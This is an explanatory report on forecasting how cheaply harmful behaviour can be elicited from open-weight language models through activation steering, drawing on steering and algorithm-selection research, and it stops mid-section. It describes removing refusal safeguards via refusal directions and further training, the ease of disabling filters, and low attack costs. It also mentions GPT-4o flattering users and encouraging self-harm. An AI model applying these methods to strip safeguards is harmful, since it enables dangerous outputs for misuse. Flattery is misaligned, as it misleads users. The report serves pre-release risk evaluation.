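# Forecasting how cheaply harmful behaviour can be elicited from the internals of open-weight models

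## Open weights, steering and the cost of an attack

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually train such a model to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid conduct such as deceiving its users, but anyone who downloads it can undo some of that training without supervision. One method that takes fairly little compute is activation steering, which alters the numbers the model computes while it runs and leaves its parameters unchanged. Some behaviours can be elicited with almost any reasonable steering setting, while others require a long search for one that works, if one exists at all.

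Some of that difference seems to show up in measurements that anyone can take before the search begins, so it may be possible to forecast search effort. Before a model's release, an evaluator would take a few measurements of its internals that need little compute, then estimate how much effort an outsider would need to bring out a given harmful behaviour. People disagree about how useful such a forecast would be. Optimists think activation measurements already predict search effort, while sceptics expect the predictions to fail on models and behaviours outside the data used to produce them. A third view is that the forecast matters little, because someone will eventually remove the safeguards on downloadable weights and developers should decide whether to release a model on that assumption.

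### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. They are stored as files of billions of numbers, which stay fixed after training unless someone changes them. The company behind a closed model keeps these files on its servers, and users reach the model only through an application or a programming interface. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, to their own machine. "Open-weight" means less than "open source", since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight models on prominent benchmarks,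 so the open-weight models discussed here are strong.

A company that serves a closed model can add safeguards outside the model. One program screens each request before the model receives it, another screens the answer, and staff can watch for misuse and close accounts. These safeguards work because every request has to pass through the company's computers. When someone runs the weights on their own computer, requests pass only through code they control. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user decides whether to switch it on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse.

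Release is also permanent. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can remove a model, which is a real obstacle for casual bad actors, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and don't have to install a corrected version.

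For a forecaster this is awkward. The developer of a closed model can discover after release that it underestimated an attack, and then repair the damage. An estimate for an open-weight model has to be good enough beforehand, and it has to hold up against people who will have the same files for years and better tools each year. (The same access also makes most steering research possible, since outsiders can't normally read or change the activations of a closed model.)

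### Activations and the residual stream

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes how a language model processes text. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an identifying number for each; in Braun's example, "cat" is 1777. It then replaces each number with a vector, a long list of numbers that the model learned in training. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, which adjust it using the surrounding tokens, so the vector for "bank" can come to encode that the sentence is about a river. From the final vector, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

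An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. The model uses the same weights for every text but computes new activations each time.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back, so that after layer $\ell$ the stream is a plain sum:

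$$h_\ell = h_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_\ell$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $o_k$ is layer $k$'s contribution. The stream may be hundreds of numbers wide in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

This additive structure makes steering simple. Layer 20 adds a vector to the stream, and someone steering the model can add another at the same point. The layers above process the sum in the same way whatever its source.

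The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a vector should change a model's output in a meaningful way. It holds that models encode features a person would recognise, such as sentiment or truthfulness, as directions in the space of activations, with distance along the direction giving the strength of the feature. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which some features roughly behave like this, from a strong version, in which nearly all of them do, and judges the strong version "almost certainly false". Steering requires only that the trait being steered roughly behaves like this. Forecasting is difficult largely because we don't know in advance whether a given trait does.

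### How to build a steering vector

"Steering vector" originally meant only a vector that made a model reproduce a particular piece of text exactly. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) presents the work that coined the term. The researchers then averaged such vectors for positive sentences and for negative ones, and used the difference between the two averages to shift sentiment. Taking a difference of averages is now a standard method, though the averages are usually of ordinary activations.

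Take formality as the trait. Collect some questions, and for each one obtain a formal answer and a casual answer. Run both through the model and record the activation at one chosen layer. Then subtract the casual average from the formal average. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, use this construction, which in symbols is

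$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(x_i^{+}) - h_\ell(x_i^{-})\right]$$

where $x_i^{+}$ is the $i$-th example with the trait and $x_i^{-}$ its partner without it. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the stream held only two numbers and that there were three questions:

| Question | Formal answer | Casual answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (2, −2) | (2, 5) |
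| 2 | (5, 1) | (0, −3) | (5, 4) |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (1, −1) | (2, 3) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (1, −2) | (3, 4) |

A steering vector of (3, 4) has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) rescales its vectors this way so that the steering strength depends only on the coefficient, the number that multiplies the vector.

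Now the model is answering a new question, and its activation at that layer is (1, 0). With a coefficient of 2, the steered activation is (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). The distance of a point along the steering direction measures how formal it is. The average formal answer sits at 4.0 and the average casual one at −1.0. Steering moves the new activation from 0.6 to 2.6, more than half of the way to the average formal answer. A coefficient of −2 would move it to −1.4, on the casual side. A coefficient of 50 would move it to 50.6, far outside the range of the examples, and there is no reason to expect the later layers to produce sensible prose from it. Braun cites earlier experiments in which strong steering degraded the text.

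Coefficients from different experiments are not directly comparable, because the vectors may be scaled differently. For example, a coefficient of 1 on the raw vector (3, 4) has the same effect as a coefficient of 5 on that vector rescaled to unit length.

Real experiments follow the same steps on a larger scale. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 traits. For each trait they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 differences at every layer. This procedure doesn't determine which layer or coefficient to use, so they had to choose both. For "hedging", the habit of qualifying every claim, the best layer they found was about halfway up the stack in the two larger models and close to the top in the smallest. For "professional", a strictly formal and businesslike tone without slang, the best layers were the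 49th of 63 in one model, the 5th of 81 in another and the 2nd of 27 in the third. (Those numbers may exaggerate how much the best layer varies, since these models write fairly formal prose anyway and a setting that does very little could still score well.) Somebody who wants a particular trait from a particular model therefore usually has to search for a layer and coefficient that work.

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual questions. Braun and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight chat model, towards 36 behaviours on multiple-choice questions. Every method they used to build the vectors made the intended answers more likely on average, but steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour. They used one fixed layer, so some of those failures may come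 from the choice of layer rather than the behaviour.

### A willing model may still be incompetent

Steering of this kind acts mainly on a model's disposition (what it tends to do, often called propensity in the literature) rather than its capability (what it can do). *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability roughly as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried, and points out that a model can be capable of a harmful act without having the propensity for it. More importantly here, a model can also have the propensity without the capability, so that it complies eagerly with a request but gets the answer wrong.

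In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used further training, not steering, to bring refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. On one biology test, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its ability. After further training, which removed the refusals and also aimed to improve biological skill, it outscored the human experts. On another class of biology task, the altered model complied but still fell short of the experts, even though its training had included material aimed at that weakness. It also did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on most of the company's biology tests.

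Evaluators have measured capability far more than propensity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which accompanied a model's release, treats the two separately, but its section on propensities reports only one assessment, of honesty. This neglect matters outside safety too. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity predictably affected how well they did tasks.

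So how easily a disposition can be elicited does not by itself measure danger. This is easy to forget when using steering researchers' scores. Robertson and colleagues grade each answer for how strongly it shows the trait and for how coherent it is, and they tell the grader that a completely incorrect answer can still get full marks for coherence. This rule is sensible for testing whether a model sounds formal, but for a harmful request, a search could reach its threshold with answers that are fluent and cooperative but wrong.

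### Cost to threshold

A trial is one setting, tried out and scored. For Robertson and colleagues this means that the model answers 100 questions with one layer and one coefficient in force, and a second language model grades the answers from 0 to 100 on trait and on coherence. The average of the two grades is the score. Cost to threshold is the number of trials up to and including the first that reaches a level fixed in advance. If $s_t$ is the score of trial $t$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, then

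$$T = \min\{t : s_t \geq \tau\}$$

The forecasting task is to predict $T$ for a given model, behaviour, search method and threshold, using features measured before the first trial.

Each of the four givens can change the answer. A search that tries settings in order will take a different number of trials from one that uses early results to choose the next trial. The threshold can matter even more. On the harmless trait "self-deprecating", the best scores that Robertson and colleagues list for their three models are 76.2, 62.6 and 57.2. Two of those models therefore reach a threshold of 60 in a finite number of trials, but none is known to reach 80. (T95, the number of trials needed to reach 95 per cent of the best score in the same search, is finite for all three because it is defined relative to that best score.) The same method on the same model can also succeed on trial 4 with one random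 seed and on trial 15 with another, so a useful forecast would give a range.

The requirement that features be "measured before the first trial" is strict, but meeting it takes little extra computation. The features come from the activations used to build the steering vector, so anyone about to steer already has those activations. In all of Robertson and colleagues' experiments combined, collecting activations, building vectors and generating the initial responses took about 50 hours of processor time, compared with roughly 4,000 for everything else.

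The number of trials is convenient for comparing searches but gives little indication of what an attacker would have to spend. The standard search in those experiments runs 50 trials. On Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google, that produces 5,000 answers of at most 256 tokens each, or up to 1.28 million tokens. Each trial takes about four minutes to generate the answers and half a minute to grade them, so the search takes 3.75 hours on one high-end graphics processor. At an assumed round figure of three dollars an hour to rent the processor, the search costs about eleven dollars.

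That sum excludes the skilled labour of defining the trait, writing the contrasting instructions, getting the code to run and spotting grading errors. Robertson and colleagues don't report the hours this took, but they do report about 700 processor-hours of exploration and development that someone repeating the work could skip. Labour may well cost the first attacker more than computing does, but it may cost later attackers almost nothing because they can copy a published setting.

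The choice of unit can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, compute and effort among the measures used in tampering tests, where evaluators deliberately alter a model to see whether its safeguards hold. They note that an attack needing thousands of training steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### What an unfinished search can show

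Many searches run out of budget before any score reaches the threshold. If that happens after 50 trials, we know only that $T$ is greater than 50, and there may be no setting that works. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Suppose that, of five searches with a budget of 50 trials each, three succeed at trials 4, 9 and 15 and two fail. Dropping the failures gives a mean of 9.3 trials, which makes the behaviour look easier to elicit than it is. Counting each failure as 50 trials gives a mean of 25.6, which is still only a lower bound. The median avoids this problem because it is 15 however long the two failed searches would have gone on.

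If none of 1,000 independent random draws succeeds, the chance of success per draw is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 0.3 per cent, so an attacker drawing in the same way should expect to need at least about 330 draws. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports the robustness of closed models as the dollar cost of finding one reliable way past the safeguards, with only a statistical lower bound where the search found none.

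A bound of this sort applies only to the method that produced it, not to attackers with better methods, who matter most in a release decision. Steering searches cause a further problem because the calculation assumes independent draws, while a good search chooses each trial based on earlier ones.

### From useful control to attack

Almost none of the research on predicting steerability set out to estimate the cost of an attack. Robertson and colleagues want to make models easier to control, and most of the traits they study are stylistic, such as talking about everything in nautical terms. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, offer their statistics as a practical check on whether a steering vector is likely to work. Their data include some safety-related behaviours, and they warn in a closing ethics section that the same knowledge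 could make it easier to manipulate models for harmful ends, but they did not measure how much easier. Using these predictors to estimate an attacker's costs extends the research beyond its original purpose, so the evidence for doing so is indirect.

This extension is plausible because at least one important safeguard, refusal, appears to be something steering can act on. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many open models depends largely on a single direction in activation space, and *Minionese* (2026) treats this result as the geometric basis for later methods of attack and defence. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates the result, though it still ties refusal to directions, finding distinct ones for different kinds of refusal.

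The harder problem is that an engineer and an attacker want different things from a search. An engineer needs a setting that works across many kinds of questions without degrading the prose, and can give up on a trait that takes too much work. An attacker may need only one usable answer out of many, may tolerate clumsy text, and can abandon steering if another kind of tampering is easier. A predictor that accurately estimates the engineer's effort could therefore still overestimate or underestimate the attacker's.

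## How optimisation research predicts the difficulty of a search

Forecasting the effort of a search is an old problem in optimisation, the field that studies how to find the best of many possible solutions. An engineer tuning a machine may have thousands of possible settings and several search methods to choose from, with little idea how long each method will take. Since the 1970s researchers have tried to predict this effort from measurements of the problem. Their predictions have sometimes halved the effort of a search, but have often failed on problems unlike those in the training data. Forecasting steering effort applies the same idea to a new kind of search, so we should expect similar strengths and weaknesses until there is evidence otherwise.

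### Peaks, plateaus and ruggedness

*Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025) traces the idea of a fitness landscape to the biologist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 compared evolution to movement over hilly ground, where each location is a genotype and its height is that genotype's fitness. Optimisation researchers use the same picture for any search. A fitness landscape consists of a set of possible solutions, a rule for which solutions are neighbours, and a score for each solution. In a steering search, a solution could be one layer with one coefficient, scored by one trial.

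The rule for neighbours matters because many methods search locally. They start at some solution, score its neighbours, move to a better one and repeat until no neighbour is better. They stop at a local optimum, which may score much lower than the global optimum, the best solution anywhere. A landscape is rugged if it has many local optima and scores change sharply between neighbours. A plateau is a region where neighbouring solutions all have the same score, so the scores don't help a local search choose where to move. In the extreme case, one solution scores 1 and all the others score 0. No method can then do better than trying solutions one after another, which takes about half a million trials on average if there are a million solutions.

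### Fitness-distance correlation

In 1995 Jones and Forrest proposed a single number for how well the scores in a landscape guide a search towards the best solution. Take a set of solutions, and for each one record its score $f_i$ and its distance $d_i$ from the global optimum. The fitness-distance correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)(d_i - \bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 \, \sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}}$$

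When higher scores are better, a value near −1 means that scores rise steadily towards the optimum. A value near 0 means that they give little guidance, and a positive value means that they tend to lead away from it. Suppose that five solutions stand in a row, with the best at one end:

| Distance from the best solution | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in landscape A | 10 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
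| Scores in landscape B | 10 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The average distance is 2 and the average score is 6. In landscape A the scores differ from their average by 4, 1, 2, −2 and −5, and the distances differ from theirs by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The products of these pairs add up to −21. The squared differences add up to 50 for the scores and 10 for the distances, so $r = -21/\sqrt{500} \approx -0.94$. Landscape B has the same five scores in a different order. Its products add up to 2, so $r \approx 0.09$.

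These values indicate roughly correctly which landscape is easier. A local search that starts at the far end of A climbs from 1 to 4 to 8 and stops at 8, the second-best score. In B, a search that starts in the middle climbs away from the best solution and stops at the point farthest from it.

It is easy to build landscapes on which the correlation between score and distance from the best solution is misleading. Suppose 101 solutions lie in a row with the best at one end, and each scores 100 minus its distance from the best, plus 3 points if that distance is even. The correlation is about −0.999, which suggests a very easy search, but every solution at an even distance is a local optimum, so a search that moves one step at a time gets stuck almost immediately. A search that can move two steps at a time reaches the best solution. The correlation can also make an easy search look hard. If scores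 rise by a thousandth of a point per step and then jump to 100 at the best solution, the correlation is only about −0.17, yet the one-step search always succeeds within 100 steps.

The formula is also hard to use in practice because it requires the location of the best solution. Someone who hasn't searched yet doesn't know that location and has to use the best solution in a sample instead.

### Difficulty depends on the method

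The two-step example shows that how hard a landscape is to search depends on the search method. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2026), in *When Is Local Search Both Effective and Efficient?*, prove a much stronger version of this. They study solutions made of $n$ yes-or-no choices, where neighbours differ in one choice. Some of their landscapes have only one peak, which can be reached from any starting point in at most $n$ steps. Even so, steepest ascent, which always moves to the best neighbour, can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with $n$. Picking at random among the improving neighbours solves the same landscapes efficiently.

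They also show that recognising an easy problem can be hard. For two of the helpful structures they define, no efficient general test exists unless P equals NP, although a computer can check a third quickly. More generally, no difficulty measure that runs in polynomial time can be accurate for every problem, unless standard assumptions of complexity theory are false.

These worst-case results don't rule out good predictions on a narrower family of problems. They also matter less for simple steering, where 60 layers and 20 coefficients give 1,200 settings, few enough to try them all. They become more relevant if an attacker steers at several layers at once, since even two of those settings can be combined in about 700,000 ways.

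### Biological landscapes

Work by Huang and colleagues is good evidence that landscape features can describe real problems as well as constructed examples like those above. Their software, GraphFLA, computes 20 features of biological landscapes. In these landscapes, the solutions are variants of a DNA, RNA or protein sequence, neighbours differ by one mutation, and the score is a laboratory measurement such as how strongly a molecule binds. The team applied GraphFLA to more than 5,300 landscapes. Most of these describe how gene-regulating proteins bind to short pieces of DNA, and 155, compiled from earlier studies, are complete, meaning that they include a measurement for every combination of the mutations studied.

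Huang and colleagues then used Evo2, an AI model trained on DNA, to rank the variants in each of the 155 complete landscapes, and compared its accuracy with the landscapes' features. Half of the 20 features correlated with accuracy at above 0.6 in absolute value, and six more at between 0.3 and 0.6. Results were similar after controlling for landscape size. Evo2 was less accurate on landscapes that were rugged, had large plateaus, or had a fitness-distance correlation close to zero or positive.

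They also ran a smaller test of search, which is a different task from predicting scores. On 20 protein landscapes, they repeatedly started from a random variant and moved greedily to better neighbours. This search came close to the best variant on smooth landscapes but did poorly on rugged ones. Ruggedness had less effect on methods that used machine learning to choose the next variants, so the effect of the landscape again depended on the method.

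None of this was a forecast, because GraphFLA computes its features after the laborious work of scoring the variants, often all of them. Missing data changes some features more than others. When Huang and colleagues deleted half the variants from an artificial landscape, a measure of how strongly mutations interfere with each other barely changed, while a measure of how easily a search can reach the best variant fell from 0.67 to 0.32. Forecasting a search requires estimating the shape of the landscape from much less data.

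### Rice's scheme

Most of this forecasting still follows a framework that John Rice set out in 1976 for choosing the best algorithm for a given problem. *Improving Automated Algorithm Selection by Advancing Fitness Landscape Analysis* (Prager, 2023) explains it in terms of four spaces. The problem space contains the problems to solve, and the algorithm space contains the available methods. The feature space contains the numbers that describe each problem, and the performance space contains the results of running each method on each problem, such as time taken.

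To use the scheme, a researcher runs every algorithm on a set of training problems, records the performance, and trains a model to predict performance from features. For a new problem $x$ with features $\phi(x)$, the model predicts a cost $\hat p$ for each algorithm $A$, and the researcher picks the cheapest:

$$\hat A(x) = \arg\min_{A}\ \hat p\,(A, \phi(x))$$

Steering fits this scheme fairly well. A problem is a model together with a behaviour, the features are activation statistics, an algorithm is a search method, and performance is the effort needed to reach the threshold. An evaluator needs the same prediction $\hat p$ to estimate how much effort a search will take, though they may not care which algorithm is best. An attacker will presumably choose the method they know that takes the least effort, so the minimum across methods also matters to the evaluator.

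Satisfiability problems have especially convenient features for predicting how long a search will take. A satisfiability problem is a logical formula made of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to find values of the variables that make every clause true, or show that there are none. To predict the running time, researchers run a solver on many formulas, compute statistics of each formula to use as features, and fit a model that relates these features to the time. They usually put the time on a logarithmic scale because solvers may finish in milliseconds or run for days. *ASlib* (2015), a library of data for comparing algorithm selection methods, lists the number of variables and the number of clauses among the common features.

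The ratio of clauses to variables illustrates why such simple statistics can work. A formula with few clauses per variable has many solutions, so a solver soon finds one, while a formula with very many leads the solver to contradictions early. Random formulas with three variables per clause are hardest between these extremes, at about 4.3 clauses per variable. A formula with 200 variables and 860 clauses is therefore typically harder than one with the same number of variables and 2,000 clauses. The ratio is much less informative for formulas from circuit design or scheduling, because those have structure that random formulas lack.

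### Exploratory landscape analysis

Many optimisation problems don't come with a formula. If the score is the fuel consumption of a simulated engine, the only way to learn about the landscape is to choose some settings and run the simulation. Researchers call this black-box optimisation. Mersmann, Bischl and colleagues (2011), in *Exploratory Landscape Analysis*, developed the standard way to obtain features for it. They sample solutions across the whole space, with a sample size proportional to the number of variables $d$, and score each one. They use a Latin hypercube design, which divides the range of each variable into equal slices and places exactly one point in each slice. From the results they compute 50 numerical measures in six groups:

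| Group | How to compute it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | Score a point between two sampled points and compare it with the weighted average of their scores; repeat 1,000 times | Whether the landscape is bowl-shaped or flat |
| Score distribution | Measure the skew, the peakedness and the number of peaks in the distribution of scores | Whether there may be several optima |
| Level sets | Split the sample into better and worse scores, then train simple classifiers to separate them by location | Whether good solutions lie in disconnected regions |
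| Fitted models | Fit linear and quadratic equations to the scores | Whether the landscape resembles one smooth hill |
| Local search | Run short searches from many points and group the places where they stop | How many optima there are, and how much of the space leads to each |
| Curvature | Estimate slopes and their rates of change at many points | How steep the landscape is, and how uneven across variables |

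Mersmann and colleagues fed these measures to a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. They found that very few of the measures were enough to sort 24 standard test functions into their five known groups. They had not yet used the measures to choose an algorithm, but hoped to do so in later work.

In *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems By Combining Exploratory Landscape Analysis*, Kerschke and Trautmann (2017) began with published results for 129 algorithms and narrowed these to 12 that complemented each other. They used the same 24 test functions, each with $d$ = 2, 3, 5 and 10 variables, for a total of 96 problems. For each problem they computed 102 features from samples of $50 \times d$ points, then trained 70 algorithm selectors.

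Studies of this kind compare a selector with two baselines. The single best solver is the algorithm with the best average performance, used on every problem. The virtual best solver is an imaginary selector that always picks the right algorithm and uses no evaluations to choose it. Kerschke and Trautmann scored each solver by the number of evaluations it used relative to the best of the 12 algorithms on that problem, so the virtual best solver scores 1 by definition. The single best solver averaged 30.37. Their best selector averaged 14.24, including the evaluations used to compute the features, and so closed 55 per cent of the gap between the two baselines.

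That headline figure depends heavily on one problem. The single best solver had a relative cost of about 1,766 on a three-variable version of one function, which accounts for 18 of the 30 points in its average. After retraining without that problem, the selector still beat the single best solver, but by less. It averaged 7.9 against 12.1, which closes 38 per cent of the gap.

The average also makes its individual choices look more accurate than they were. It picked the best algorithm on only 17 of the 96 problems, while always using the single best solver would have been right on 14. Much of the gain came from avoiding very bad choices. That is encouraging for rough forecasting, since a predictor that can tell a search of 10 trials from one of 1,000 could be useful even if it can't tell 10 from 15.

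Many algorithms never solved some of the problems, so Kerschke and Trautmann gave each failure a penalty score of 36,690, ten times the worst successful result. The choice of penalty can decide which method looks best on average, and unfinished steering searches present the same difficulty. Kerschke and Trautmann also tested each selector on one problem at a time after training it on the other 95, which included the same function with a different number of variables. This made the test easier than one on a new function would be.

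### What the features cost

A sample of $50 \times d$ points, where $d$ is the number of variables, is small compared with a search that takes a million evaluations, as some of these did, but large compared with a short search. A steering search over one layer and one coefficient has two variables, so the usual recommendation would be 100 trials. The standard search in the experiments by Robertson and colleagues runs only 50, so applying exploratory landscape analysis directly would take twice as many trials as the search it was meant to forecast.

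van der Blom and Vermetten (2026), in *On the Influence of the Feature Computation Budget on Per-Instance Algorithm Selection*, studied this trade-off in 1,440 combinations of problems, algorithms and budgets. They counted the evaluations spent on features against the selector's total budget, which they say earlier papers did not always make clear. Selection was still worthwhile in most cases, even with a quarter of the budget spent on features. On average, though, that spending explained about a fifth of the selector's shortfall from the virtual best solver. With one set of problems and all 22 algorithms available, the selector consistently did worse than simply using the single best solver.

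van der Blom and Vermetten contrast this with satisfiability, where some features come directly from the file that contains the formula and use up none of the search budget. Activation statistics are like formula statistics in this respect, since they use up no trials, which makes them pre-search features. The measures of Mersmann and colleagues correspond to probing features, which require a few trials first. Satisfiability researchers use probing features as well, by running a solver briefly and recording how it gets on. Some steering predictors likewise need a few trials and some need none.

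The similarity to formulas is limited because a formula file contains the entire problem, so any fact about its difficulty can in principle be computed from it. Activation statistics describe the model before anyone steers it. Whether a trial succeeds also depends on how the later layers process the altered activations and how the grader scores the answer, which statistics from one layer don't measure. Leaving out these factors is part of the reason the statistics take little compute.

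### Features that depend on the sample

Renau, Doerr and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploratory Landscape Analysis is Strongly Sensitive to the Sampling Strategy* that many landscape features converge to different values depending on the sampling method. Researchers had long assumed that, with enough samples, a feature would converge to its true value. Renau and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the 24 test functions from 46 features. It was right 94 per cent of the time when both the training and test sets used 300 uniformly random points, but only 35 per cent of the time when the test points came from one type of Latin hypercube instead. With ten times as many points, the same switch lowered accuracy from 98 to 34 per cent.

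For steering, the closest equivalent to the sampling scheme is the set of contrasting examples. Two evaluators who use different questions to measure the same trait in the same model could get different activation statistics, and collecting more questions of the same kind wouldn't necessarily make their results agree. A predictor should therefore come with the examples its makers used, or at least instructions for producing similar ones.

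Cenikj, Nikolikj and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization*, list this sensitivity among the main weaknesses of landscape features, along with poor performance on new problems. They also note that most experiments use at most 10 or 20 variables.

### Predictors that learn the wrong thing

A predictor can do well in tests by relying on information that has nothing to do with difficulty. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) checks for this using search algorithms that consider only the order of the scores. Stretching the scores without changing their order doesn't affect how these algorithms behave, so it shouldn't affect a good predictor either. Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict how often one such algorithm would beat another. It explained 85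 per cent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.85$) on the original test problems, but 23 per cent on stretched versions of the same problems.

A model that used only features unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 on both sets. When Tanaka and colleagues computed all the features from the ranks of the scores, the result was 0.66 on both. The rank-based features had come last among the alternatives on the original problems, so a researcher who relied on the ordinary test would have rejected the most reliable version. Evaluators could check steering predictors in a similar way. For example, if a search rescales every steering vector to length 1, doubling the raw vectors beforehand can't change the search, so it shouldn't change the forecast.

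The way researchers divide problems into training and test sets can hide the same fault. The 24 standard functions each come in many versions, which are mostly shifted or rotated copies. A common practice is to train on some versions of every function and test on the others. Petelin and Cenikj (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, tested this practice with features they had designed to be useless for choosing an algorithm, such as the average sine of the scores. They asked each model to rank five algorithms and counted the share of pairs that it put in the wrong order:

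| Information given to the model | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| None (random ranking) | about 50% |
| Average rank of each algorithm | about 30% |
| Deliberately uninformative features | about 13% |
| Standard landscape features | about 10% |
| Only the name of the function | about 5% |

A model can use a function's name to make predictions because it has already seen how the algorithms perform on other versions of that function, even though the name contains no information about why the function is hard. When Petelin and Cenikj kept whole functions out of the training data, every model except the random one performed about equally well, so the landscape features added almost nothing to the average ranks. Some of van der Blom and Vermetten's favourable results come from the easier test, which uses new versions of functions in the training data, though they state that they were not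 studying new types of problem.

Steering datasets are small and full of near-copies. If a predictor is trained on the trait "formal" in one model, its success on "formal" in another model, or on "professional" in the same one, may therefore be mostly memorisation. A convincing test would exclude entire families of traits and models from training, then measure accuracy on them.

### Moving to new kinds of problem

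Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) ran a test of roughly this kind in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*. They used two collections of artificial functions and two of practical problems, one about planning a robot arm's movements and the other about planning drones' paths. They trained selectors on one collection, tested them on the others, and compared them with a baseline that ignored the features and predicted each algorithm's average performance in training.

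The features helped only sporadically. With six variables they mostly gave no benefit, apart from one large gain when a selector trained on artificial functions chose algorithms for drone paths. With more variables there were some modest gains, but in many cases the selector failed to beat the baseline. One reason Cenikj and colleagues found was that, where a single algorithm was best on most of the training problems, the selector learned to recommend it almost every time and so became nearly identical to the baseline. They also found that the practical problems had very different features from the artificial ones, so the selectors had to extrapolate.

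Removing irrelevant information did not reliably solve this problem. Rescaling the scores to a common range is a standard remedy, and it fits the advice of Tanaka and colleagues to discard information the algorithms don't use. But in the one big success with six variables, it reduced the gain from as much as 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, to between 0.1 and 0.4. The absolute size of the scores was apparently useful in that case, and nobody could have known that without trying both versions.

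Broader training data did help. When Cenikj and colleagues merged all four collections and trained on a mixture, every selector beat the baseline. The test problems still came from the same four collections, so this result supports using a selector on new drone paths after training it on other drone paths, but it doesn't support using the selector on a fifth kind of problem. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who wants to forecast how hard it is to elicit deception would need data from past searches for deception or something close to it. A large collection of searches for nautical or formal speech might not be enough.

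## The view that activation geometry forecasts the cost of steering

A steering vector that does almost nothing at one layer can work well a few layers away. Robertson and colleagues base their case for forecasting on this observation. They argue that when steering fails, a useful direction usually still exists, and the obstacle is the number of trials it takes to find a layer and coefficient that work. Researchers often conclude instead that the model doesn't represent the trait as a single direction. Robertson and colleagues also argue that researchers can use the geometry of the activations, mainly how closely the differences between examples point the same way, to predict before the first trial where to search and how long the search is likely to take.

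Knowing which layers to search makes a search shorter, but it doesn't tell an evaluator how long the search will take. There is better evidence that activation geometry helps evaluators choose layers than that it predicts the length of the search.

### Most traits have a setting that works

Robertson and colleagues tested 20 traits on three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 27B, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They ran 29,254 trials across these 60 combinations of trait and model and collected about 2.9 million answers.

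The score averages the grades for trait and coherence, so a perfectly coherent answer that shows none of the trait gets 50. Only a score well above 50 is evidence that steering had much effect. The best setting scored at least 80 in 34 of the 60 combinations and below 65 in only seven.

Gemma 3 27B was the easiest model to steer, with 17 of the 20 traits reaching 80. On ten traits, its best steering setting also beat the model's average score when it was simply instructed to show the trait. Only seven traits reached 80 on Gemma 2 2B and ten on Llama. The claim that a useful direction usually exists is therefore well supported for Gemma 3 27B but less certain for the other two models, though a longer search might have found better settings for them.

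### How the search chooses its trials

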